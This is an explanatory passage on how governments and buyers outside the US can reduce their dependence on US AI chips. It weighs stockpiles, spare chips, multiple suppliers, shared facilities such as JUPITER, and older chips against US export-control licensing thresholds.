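Liu and Turobov published a more detailed comparison at Cambridge in November 2026. They compared their supply chain map, which covers 47 countries and territories, with what 117 policy documents mention. They argue that a government may overlook strengths it already has and dependencies it could reduce.

About a third of all the mentions concerned four of the map's 137 elements: public subsidies and investment, standards, rules on hosting and data, and national or specialized datasets. None of these is hardware. About 45 elements, a third of the total, didn't appear in any document. Liu and Turobov write that policies focus on familiar things, such as language models and capital investment, and miss the materials, design services, packaging and networking equipment that make them usable.

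This is a useful warning for a government looking for an alternative to US chips. An EU factory that makes excellent processors would still need memory from South Korea, packaging, and design software that comes mainly from the United States. But the count doesn't measure size or importance. Each element counts once per country, however many companies there supply it, so TSMC's factories add no more to Taiwan's total than a minor cable supplier might add to another country's. The comparison is therefore better for finding gaps than for judging which countries could withstand a US cutoff.

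*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) calls the usual view the "N-2 problem", in which every country except two depends on the United States, China or both. Most buyers can't replace US supply, so their practical task is to limit the damage from losing it.

### Partial protection

*Stockpiles* work much better for uranium than for chips. European utilities typically hold enough uranium for about three years, and it stays usable in storage, but an AI chip loses much of its value in three years even if it is never used. Large numbers of idle servers might also make BIS suspect that the owner plans to resell them. Keeping spares makes more sense. For the Frankfurt operator with 5,000 H100s, 450 spares would cover about a year of faults even if it couldn't repair any chips, and would add 9% to its chip spending.

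Buying from several suppliers protects a company from only some risks. If it buys AMD chips as well as Nvidia's, it can bargain over prices and is less exposed if one runs short, but both are US companies subject to US export controls. Adding Korean chips helps if BIS restricts sales by private letter, since a letter to Nvidia doesn't bind FuriosaAI. It wouldn't help if BIS put the buyer's country on the license list or the buyer on the Entity List, because the Korean chips would then need a license too.

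Using a second kind of chip costs money even when supply is normal, because engineers have to test and maintain software for both. The cost is lowest for running finished models, where the buyer may need to adapt only a few programs. In the model by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, this spending improves the buyer's best alternative. But if the second chip also needs US permission, that alternative is worth much less in a dispute with Washington than in one with Nvidia.

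*Shared facilities* let several countries use chips in a place where the owner needs no license. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing program, paid for about half of Germany's JUPITER, and researchers in other member countries can apply for time on it. If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, Polish researchers could have used JUPITER's chips without using any of Poland's cap. Thai universities could buy a share of a data center in Japan, which would need no license for its chips as long as it didn't serve large Chinese customers. The universities would then depend on the Japanese government and on Japan staying off the list, rather than on a US cloud company.

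*Older chips* are the easiest to get, but not as easy as the name suggests. Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020 and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992 TPP

That is just above the limit of 4,800, so a Thai buyer needs a license even for a six-year-old design. The V100 from 2017 scores about 2,000 and falls outside the control, but it has at most 32 gigabytes of memory and uses a lot of power for its performance.

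Older chips are more useful to a buyer that already owns them. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single H100, and two H100s would leave room for many users' data at once. A hospital group that runs such a model to summarize patient records could probably keep using its current chips for several years after losing access to new ones.
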